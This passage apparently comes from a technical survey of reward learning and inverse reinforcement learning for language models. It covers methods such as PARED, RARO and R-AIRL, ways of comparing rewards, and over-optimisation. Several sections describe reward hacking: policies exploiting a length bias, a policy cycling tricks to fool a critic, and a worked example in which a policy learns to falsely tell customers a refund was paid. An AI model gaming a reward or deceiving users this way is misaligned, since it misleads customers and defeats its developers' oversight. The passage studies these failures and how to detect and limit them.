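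### Are rewards easier to learn than policies?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, begin with the objection that sampling creates no information, and prove a version of it. If a reward model can represent exactly the same functions as a policy's log-probabilities, then fitting the reward and training a policy on it gives the same result as fitting the policy directly. This assumes that both steps find the best solution and that the policy gets a matching entropy bonus.

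They think the practical benefit comes from problems where checking an answer is simpler than producing one. For example, if the puzzle is to combine 1, 2, 3 and 8 to make 24, checking 8 × 3 × (2 − 1) takes one calculation, but finding it takes a search. A small dataset may be enough to learn the check but not the search. Reinforcement learning can then do the search, using computation instead of data. In their terms, the learner only has to consider policies that are best under some simple reward.

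This advantage disappears if the learner fits a Q-function, because a Q-value already includes everything that follows an action. Swamy and colleagues make this argument about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model's own log-probabilities on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The same argument applies to IQ-Learn and to rewards read from a fine-tuned model's logits.

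Their experiments compare two ways of using the same human preferences between summaries of online posts. The offline method runs DPO on the human comparisons. The online method fits a separate reward model to those comparisons, samples 25 summaries per post, and runs DPO on the ones the reward model ranks highest and lowest. Both start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same optimiser and settings. With GPT-4o as judge, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the data.

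They then looked for evidence against their explanation. Nearly tripling the sampled training data barely helped, so the number of samples doesn't explain the gap. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose between summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is comparatively simple. When the task was to write a two-word summary, which is barely harder than judging one, the online advantage fell to about 1 point. The advantage disappeared when the reward was overlap with a reference summary, since a model that knew the reference could just copy it.

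Two-word summaries may leave less room for any method to improve, so that test is not decisive. The bigger limitation for our purposes is that all of this starts from comparisons, which include a rejected answer. A learner with only demonstrations has to find its own bad examples and can't be sure they are bad.

### Turning the contrast into a reward

The usual starting point is a policy that earns reward while staying close to a reference model:

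π(reply) ∝ π_ref(reply) · exp(r(reply) ÷ β)

Here β sets the cost of moving away from the reference. Zeng and colleagues describe learning r by making the demonstrated replies as probable as possible under this policy. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov derive the gradient:

gradient = (1/β) · (average slope of r on demonstrations − average slope of r on the policy's own replies)

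Each reward update raises the reward of demonstrated replies and lowers the reward of sampled ones, as in maximum-entropy IRL. The policy then trains on the new reward and generates new replies for the next update, as in GAIL.

Suppose the reference model answers a complaint with a replacement 50% of the time, a refund 30% and a voucher 20%, while the agent does so 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. With β = 1 and no limit on what the reward can depend on, the best rewards are the logs of the ratios: 0.34, −0.41 and −0.69. Training on these rewards gives the model the agent's percentages, but ordinary fine-tuning would do the same without any samples. A method can improve on fine-tuning only if it limits what the reward can depend on or brings in other information, which the methods below do in different ways.

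*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN. SPIN runs DPO with the demonstrated reply as the better answer and the model's own reply as the worse one, then repeats the process with the updated model. Its reward is the log-ratio of the probabilities that the current and previous models give a reply.

Swamy and colleagues prove that a simplified SPIN, with a linear loss and samples from the current model, gives the same update on average as fine-tuning. In the example, the demonstrations raise the model's score for a replacement by 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The samples lower it by an average of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, because the model's replies follow its own probabilities, so sampling adds noise to each update without changing its average.

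Unlike a linear loss, the actual DPO loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well. A pair with a margin of 0 gets a weight of 0.5, and a pair with a margin of 2 gets 0.12. Every margin is zero at the start of a round, so the first update still points, on average, in the same direction as fine-tuning. Later updates give more weight to demonstrations that the model separates poorly from its own replies.

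*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024), as Wiliński and colleagues describe it, trains a discriminator to separate the fine-tuned model's replies from those of the model before fine-tuning. The discriminator isn't trained on the demonstrations themselves, which reduces the risk that it learns to recognise who wrote a reply instead of how good it is. If the demonstrations were included, a support agent's typing errors, for instance, would identify the human replies, and a reward based on those errors would teach the model to misspell words.

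The drawback is that the fine-tuned model's outputs serve as the standard for the reward, so if the model offers vouchers too often, the reward may favour them. Sun and van der Schaar kept the discriminator fixed and used it to choose among several samples from the fine-tuned model. They left repeated rounds of discriminator and policy training to later work.

### A reward with eight features

Wiliński and colleagues call their method PARED. Its discriminator uses eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 coefficients and a constant for each audience. PARED refits these values during training. The table shows win rates against the original Qwen model.

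| Demonstrations | SFT | PARED without SFT | SFT, then PARED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| 500 | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |

With 500 demonstrations, PARED beat fine-tuning even without fine-tuning the model first, as we would expect if learning a simple reward takes less data than learning a policy. With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED did worse than fine-tuning unless the model was fine-tuned first.

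But the features include helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from Gemma 3 27B, a model nine times the size of the policy. Training the original model on the plain average of those ratings, without demonstrations, gave a win rate of 72.4%, as good as PARED's 72.1%. The demonstrations still clearly helped in the main experiment, where the plain average made the fine-tuned model worse. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, the ratings were more useful without the demonstrations. PARED raised the fine-tuned model's win rate from 50.1% to 61.8%, but the plain average raised it to 75.9%.

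PARED also shows that a policy can exploit a reward that stays fixed while the policy changes. The GPT-5.1 demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. The first discriminator gave length a positive coefficient for both audiences, so a policy trained on it could raise its reward by writing longer replies. With that discriminator held fixed, average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and by the end the discriminator nearly always rated the policy's replies as more expert-like than the expert's own. With refitting, average length stayed near 648 tokens. The researchers then removed length from the features and ran everything again.

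| Features | Starting model | Fixed reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length | Original | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length | Fine-tuned | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | Fine-tuned | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Refitting improved the fine-tuned model by almost 28 points when the reward included length as a feature, and by about 1 point when it didn't. Removing one bad feature therefore achieved nearly as much as repeated refitting. It also changed the conclusion about skipping fine-tuning, because PARED then brought the original model to 84.6%, above the 79.0% that fine-tuning reached. A developer could find this problem because length was a named feature with its own coefficient, but the problem would have been hidden in a neural reward.

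Language models wrote the demonstrations, rated the features and judged the results, so we don't know whether people would prefer the new replies. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each pair in both orders, which guards against bias toward the first reply but not toward certain styles. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from style or length. Their confidence intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

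### Learning to reason from answers alone

Cai and colleagues use questions paired with expert answers that include no reasoning. Fine-tuning can teach a model to state these answers, but it can't easily teach the reasoning that leads to them. This is because the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that might precede it, and there are too many to add up. Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), lets the model generate any reasoning and rewards only the answer.

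One language model acts as both the policy and a critic, which provides the reward. The critic is given the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets 1 point for a correct pick, and the policy gets 1 point when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both get part of a point for a tie. In one setting the critic gets 0.55 points for a tie, so it should pick an answer only if the chance of being right is above 55%.

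GAIL's discriminator can do no better than chance once the policy matches the expert. The pairwise design addresses this weakness by using a critic that compares the expert's answer with the policy's and can rate them as tied.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In DeepMath, it solves harder maths problems, and in the poetry task, it writes a poem that GPT-5 compares with an expert's. The last column shows the results of training with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

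| Task | Model size | SFT | DPO on the model's own answers | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 35.7% | 33.0% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath | 7B | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the expert | 7B | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | None available |

RARO came closest to matching training with the verifier on Countdown, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. On DeepMath, where checking can mean solving the problem again, it was about 9 points behind. This fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

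Much of RARO's advantage over fine-tuning comes from reasoning before answering. On Countdown, RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens to reason in and 61.3% with 4,096, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% however many tokens it had. Online practice is useful because it helps a model learn to recover from mistakes. The RARO model, for example, learned during training to try combinations and go back when a total was too high.

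The method takes a lot of compute and is somewhat delicate. For each question, the policy makes several attempts and the critic reasons about each one separately. On Countdown, the method needed more training steps than the verifier did to reach a similar accuracy. Removing the critic's reasoning lowered accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as fine-tuning. Removing the store of past answers on which the critic also trains lowered accuracy too, because the policy then cycled through a fixed set of tricks to fool the critic. On poetry, the rewards of both policy and critic swung up and down during training, though quality improved overall.

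The trained critic is useful for judging answers: using it in a knockout tournament between 16 answers to each DeepMath question raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. It is less useful for describing what the experts valued. Cai and colleagues note that its preferences can differ greatly between stages of training, and that they could not easily extract a stable set of criteria from its explanations.

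### Rewards for steps of reasoning

When the log does contain the expert's reasoning, a discriminator can score each step of it. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) adapt AIRL to do this in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and call the result R-AIRL. Its discriminator scores every token, every fifteenth token, or only the last token.

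R-AIRL labels the model's samples by their final answers. A sample counts as a good example if its answer matches the expert's and a bad one if it doesn't. The bad examples also include copies of the expert's reasoning into which the researchers have inserted errors. The discriminator therefore can't succeed by recognising the expert's style. In a test on GSM8K with a 3B model, labelling samples by their answers instead of their source raised accuracy from 31% to 56%.

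The table compares the results for two of the three models that Fanconi and colleagues trained. MMLU-Pro contains difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

| Test | Model | SFT | R-AIRL, last token scored | R-AIRL, every token scored | Reward for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 38.4% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
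| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 43.8% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 37.9% | 48.4% |

Across three models and three tests, the version of R-AIRL that scores only the last token beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, sometimes by less than the margin of error. A plain reward for correct answers beat every version of R-AIRL in all nine. If the expert's final answers are right, a developer could reward samples for matching them and skip the discriminator. That wouldn't work for a support chat, which has no final answer to compare and where two quite different replies may both be good.

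The discriminator can help locate an error within a solution, which a reward for correct answers can't do. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single error into a correct solution, the version that scores every token showed its sharpest drop within one token of the error 48 to 66% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. Yet this per-token reward was the least stable to train on. They suggest that it amplifies the discriminator's mistakes, since every misjudged token sends the policy a wrong signal. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

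*rePIRL* also alternates between updating a policy and updating a reward for individual steps. Its theoretical framework covers both online and offline ways of learning such rewards, and it did better than existing methods in the paper's experiments on maths and coding.

### Which comparisons isolate the effect of sampling?

Few of these experiments isolate the effect of sampling. Compared with fine-tuning, RARO also lets the model reason, PARED also uses another model's ratings, and R-AIRL also checks final answers. Any of these differences could account for part of the improvement.

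DPO on demonstrations and the model's own answers is a closer test, because it starts from the fine-tuned model and adds no other information. Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of it and reported the best round. Accuracy on Countdown hardly changed, and on DeepMath it fell at all three model sizes. The exception was poetry with the 3B model, where the win rate rose from 2.3 to 6.6%. Wiliński and colleagues ran DPO on saved replies, and the win rate rose from 79.0 to 82.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Accuracy also improved little in the earlier experiments with T5, which varied only the share of the model's own text in IQ-Learn. In each case the reward consists of the model's own probabilities or Q-values, and Swamy and colleagues would expect samples to add least with such a reward.

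Their own experiment remains the best-controlled one, since the human data, starting model and optimiser stay the same. But it tests a separate reward and fresh samples together, and it uses preferences rather than demonstrations. The nearest equivalent for demonstrations is PARED's comparison of a policy trained with a fixed reward and one trained with a refitted reward. Both policies train on fresh samples, though, so the difference between them measures the value of updating the reward, not of sampling.

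## How can a recovered reward be tested, and what happens when it is optimised?

A simulator has a known reward, so researchers can hide it from an IRL method and then compare it with the reward the method recovers. A customer support log has no known reward to compare against, so most of what researchers know about testing recovered rewards comes from simulators, and only part of it carries over to text.

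### Tests against a known reward

The easiest test scores a set of trajectories with both rewards and measures the correlation between the returns. Shaping can make this test misleading when episodes start in different states. Suppose two unrelated rewards give uncorrelated returns, each with a standard deviation of 1 point across chats. Adding 100 points to every chat about a late parcel under both rewards wouldn't change any agent's behaviour, because agents don't choose which complaint arrives. But if half the chats are about late parcels, it would raise the correlation from 0 to more than 0.999.

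Another test is to train a new policy on the recovered reward and score that policy with the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward looks bad in this test if the reinforcement learning fails, and that a bad reward can pass. Suppose customers are best served by a replacement, then a refund, then a voucher, and the recovered reward swaps the last two. The new policy will still send replacements, so the mistake shows only when replacements run out.

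Retraining in a changed environment can catch such mistakes, but only for the changes that are tested. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the loss from using a recovered reward in a new environment, and the bound grows with the square root of a measure of poor data coverage. If the best new policy visits some states 100 times as often as the data do, the bound can be ten times looser than with perfect coverage.

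Gleave and colleagues ran both tests in a maze where a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. A second version of the maze had the wall in a different place. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance from the true reward | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
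| AIRL, states only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. Policies trained from scratch on the same rewards failed badly. During AIRL's training, the reward had to be right only along the paths its policy took, and a new policy starts out taking different paths.

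### Distances that ignore shaping

The distances in the table come from EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two rewards without training a policy. It first removes the effect of shaping:

adjusted R(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + average of [γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the averages subtract it again. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

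distance = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

The distance is 0 between equivalent rewards, 0.71 between unrelated ones and 1 between opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret, the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward. This limit is proportional to K, the largest factor by which either reward's optimal policy makes a transition more often than that transition appears in the chosen set.

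The Mirage reward, designed to show why K matters, equals the true reward except near one spot far from the expert's path, where it is higher than at the goal. On expert trajectories, its distance from the true reward was 0.00005, so a log of good demonstrations is close to the worst data for this test. Only a mixture of expert and random trajectories revealed the difference, giving the distance of 0.40 in the table.

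EPIC ignores the environment's dynamics, so it also asks for the reward of impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is inaccurate there because nothing like those transitions appeared in its training data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the dynamics instead. One of their adjustments is

adjusted R(s,a) = average of [R(s,a,s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)]

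where V is the value of each state for a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. This removes shaping and also the ambiguity over how a reward depends on the next state. Rescaling then removes differences in size.

In the earlier example, rewards A and B explained the same support agent's behaviour, although B gave 9 points for looking up an order. Here are both after the adjustment, with γ = 0.9.

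| Action | A, original shop | B, original shop | A, half of look-ups fail | B, half of look-ups fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a voucher | −0.18 | −0.18 | 0.16 | −2.09 |
| Look up the order | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.16 | 2.09 |
| Send a replacement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pay a refund | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The distance between A and B is zero in the original shop but nonzero when look-ups can fail, so the comparison has to use the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used.

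Skalse and colleagues prove that their distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, its correlation with regret was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates of the distance are less accurate in continuous environments. For a simulated arm, the estimated distance was 0.90 between two equivalent rewards and 1.71 between two opposite ones, so the estimates could rank rewards by closeness but could not establish that any one reward was accurate.

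### A small error and a large regret

Fluri and colleagues showed in 2024 that a reward can have a low error on its training distribution, yet optimising it can still produce a very bad policy. Suppose half the ordinary replies in a log solve the customer's problem and have a true reward of 1, while the other half have a true reward of 0. One reply in 1,000 falsely tells the customer that a refund has been paid, which has a true reward of −1. The recovered reward is correct for the ordinary replies but gives the false claim a reward of 2, perhaps because it reads like a genuine confirmation.

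This reward passes every test on the log. Its average error is 0.003, its correlation with the true reward is 0.98, and it correctly orders 99.6% of the pairs whose true rewards differ. But the policy that maximises it tells every customer that the refund has been paid. That policy earns −1, while copying the log would earn 0.50.

The damage depends on how hard we optimise the recovered reward. One way to optimise it is to sample several replies from a model that imitates the logged replies and send the one with the highest recovered reward.

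| Replies sampled | Average recovered reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | −0.26 |

Up to about eight samples, the reward is a good guide. After that the two columns part, which researchers call over-optimisation.

A lower average error doesn't solve the problem by itself. If a kind of reply has probability p in the log, an average error of ε allows an error of up to ε ÷ p on that kind. With ε = 0.003 and p = 0.001, the error can reach 3 points, as in the example. Almost all possible 80-token replies have probabilities so close to zero that the average error puts practically no limit on the errors for them. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a fitted reward by the true reward of the policy it produces, not by its prediction error on the original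 data.

One remedy is to refit the reward as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new labels, by giving more weight to stored comparisons of responses that the current policy is more likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chat. Once a policy always makes the false promise, the weight of examples containing that promise rises 1,000-fold. But the method relies on stored judgements, and a log of demonstrations has no judgement against the false promises it contains.

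### What staying close to the log prevents

Developers usually limit over-optimisation with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. If that model writes like the log, the best policies in the example do as follows at different penalty strengths β:

| β | False promises | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 98% | −0.96 |

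A moderate penalty prevents this failure and still improves on the logged behaviour. But we could find the best β only because we know the true reward. A penalty also can't correct a consistent bad habit in the log, because the penalty pulls the policy towards the logged behaviour, including that habit.

Another weakness is that the KL divergence from favouring a rare reply grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Suppose a reply has a probability of one in a million and the recovered reward overrates it by 1,000 points. Moving 1% of the policy's probability to that reply adds about 10 points to the average recovered reward but produces a KL divergence of only 0.08. If even rarer replies have even larger errors, the recovered reward can rise without limit while the true reward barely changes.

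Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common. With light-tailed errors, true reward keeps rising as the penalty is relaxed. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future rewards may not be.

The χ² divergence charges for rarity itself. Always making the false promise has a KL divergence of 6.9 from the log and a χ² divergence of 999. It also gives a simple guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations over the log, and let c be their correlation, which must be positive. The recovered reward is then c times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error of size √(1 − c²), and no policy can raise the average of that error by more than √χ² times its size. So

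gain in true reward ≥ (gain in recovered reward − √(1 − c²) · √χ²) ÷ c

In the example, a policy that writes only replies that solve the problem has a χ² divergence of about 1. The formula guarantees that this policy gains at least 0.41 points over the log, and the actual gain is 0.50. For the policy that always makes the false promise, the formula allows a loss of up to 1.51 points, and the actual loss is 1.50.

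*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that optimising with a χ² penalty on the state-action distribution improves the true reward. It also tests the penalty in environments known for reward hacking, where policies exploit flaws in a reward. In all of them, the χ² penalty beat the usual penalty on individual actions. An action-level penalty is small for one odd reply early in a chat, even though that reply can lead to a conversation unlike any in the log.

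### Judging a reward for text

Tests on text need a substitute for the true reward. Researchers can measure the recovered reward's accuracy on reply pairs that people have already ranked. They can also have a person or a model compare the trained policy's replies, as in the experiments with PARED, or treat a second reward model as the true reward.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of a policy optimised for it. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B after flipping different shares of the training labels, then treated each model in turn as the true reward for the other nine. This gave 90 pairs in which they could measure both accuracy and policy performance.

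Accuracy only partly predicted performance. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several samples, and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. On maths prompts, the correlation after reinforcement learning was only 0.15. All ten models share any mistakes that come from Llama 3 and the common training data, so accuracy may predict performance even less well when human judgement is the ground truth.

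*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) suggests one reason is that benchmarks contain other models' replies, whereas training applies the reward to the policy's own. When Wen and colleagues tested on the policy's own replies, the correlation rose slightly for reinforcement learning, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for picking the best sample. The choice of replies to compare mattered more. For reinforcement learning, the most informative pairs compared a top reply with a middling one, because a strongly optimised policy's replies end up in that range.

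### Recovering what a model was trained to do

Researchers can also test IRL on text by training a language model on a known reward, as Bou and colleagues did, and checking whether IRL recovers that reward from the model's replies. If it does, an auditor might use the same method on a model whose training objective is secret.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) learned a reward from two small Pythia models trained to avoid toxic text. The reward uses one linear layer on top of the model's internal representation and is trained to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin. The abstract reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences, but the detailed results list 84.2% for the 70-million-parameter model and 88.5% for the 410-million-parameter model.

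These percentages measure how well the reward sorts 500 held-out sentences into toxic and non-toxic ones. The training sentences were sorted the same way, so a high score partly shows that language models represent toxicity, regardless of what this model was trained to do. One result does point to the model itself, because the recovered reward for the smaller model was no better than guessing when the original toxicity training had gone badly.

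Accuracy is also weak evidence of which reward the method has found. Saving the reward after each of 60 passes through the data gave 60 different rewards. Eight of them classified text about equally well, but some of the eight mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. It is a weakness for an audit, because the auditor has to determine which objective the model has and can't settle that by preference.

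A stronger test is to train a fresh copy of the model on the recovered reward. The smaller model then wrote toxic text 6.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% when trained on the original reward and 12.4% before training on either. The larger model's rate of 22.3% with the recovered reward is weak evidence, because the original reward had only lowered it from 23.7% to 22.2%.

Bou and colleagues replaced the single reward with a Bayesian distribution over rewards. They split the data into five rounds and used each round's result as the prior for the next. Pairwise accuracy was about 75 to 76% with either a single round or five, but five rounds made the distribution much narrower by their measure. The logarithm of its volume fell from −196 to −897. If the reward has one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in Llama 3.2 1B's internal representation, the typical uncertainty of a weight fell by about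 16%. Rewards with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how uncertain they are, though a narrow distribution can still be centred on the wrong reward.

Bou and colleagues then trained policies on the average reward from each round. The first round's reward led to fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but are meaningless. Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and cut toxicity about as much as the original reward did. They attribute the improvement to the narrower distribution, but the first reward was also learned from only a fifth of the data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

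The researchers also planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts. The variance of the reward could be used to identify the affected replies with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, while an ordinary toxicity score did barely better than chance. An auditor could use the variance to decide where not to trust the reward.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. They train a reward to distinguish the trained model's reply from several replies by the earlier model. Its correlation with the known training reward was at least 0.89, and new policies trained on it won 48 to 52% of comparisons with the original trained model. They accept that many rewards would explain the same change, and seek only one that explains it faithfully.

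They next split the reward into interpretable features and flag those that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of reward hacking. The flagged features detected hacked replies with a precision above 90%. But the method needs examples of a fault before it can find the features behind it, so it is better suited to diagnosing known problems than to discovering new ones.

### Rewards written as code

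Inspection is easier if the reward is readable from the start. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward as a Python program:

1. The language model reads some expert trajectories and some random ones, and writes several programs that should score expert states higher.
2. Each program gets a fitness score, using AIRL's discriminator loss.
3. The language model revises the better programs after seeing states they scored wrongly, and the best versions survive to the next round.
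4. If needed, a policy trains on the best program, and its behaviour supplies new negative examples.

The first three steps work offline, given some random behaviour for contrast. They were enough for BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, and for tasks in an Android clock app. The simulated robots also needed the fourth step. The table shows success rates on BabyAI, where GRACE had eight expert trajectories per task and GAIL had 2,000.

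| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors in order | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Sort two balls by colour | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks with one reward | 95% | 31% | 92% |

This is a strong result from so few demonstrations, and it fits the argument that a reward can be simpler to learn than a policy. But although the programs ranked held-out expert states above negative ones perfectly on every BabyAI task, the policy trained on them for the matching-door task succeeded less than half as often as with the true reward. On the two-door task, GRACE often produced programs that ignored the order of the doors. Sapora and colleagues note that one suitable negative example fixes such a mistake, but someone has to notice the mistake before they can supply the example.

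Reading a reward function's code can reveal problems before anyone trains a policy on it. The program for setting a timer gives full reward once the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer hasn't started. That is fine if the task is only to enter the time, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the timer running.

The printed program for Hopper, the one-legged robot, contains an error that is easy to miss. A comment describes one line as a bonus for negative values of the first measurement, which experts tend to have, but the line adds twice the negative value, which lowers the reward. Over the whole program, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, the reverse of what the comment describes. Policies trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards still averaged 2,143, compared with 2,212 for the true reward, so retraining alone would not have revealed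 the error.

Code also suits some rewards better than others. Sapora and colleagues found that GRACE performed poorly with the many measurements of the Humanoid robot, where GAIL did better with 200 trajectories, and they expect similar trouble with images and sound. A program for the shop could easily check whether a promised refund appears in the order record. Checking whether an apology sounds sincere would probably take another learned model, which would also need testing.
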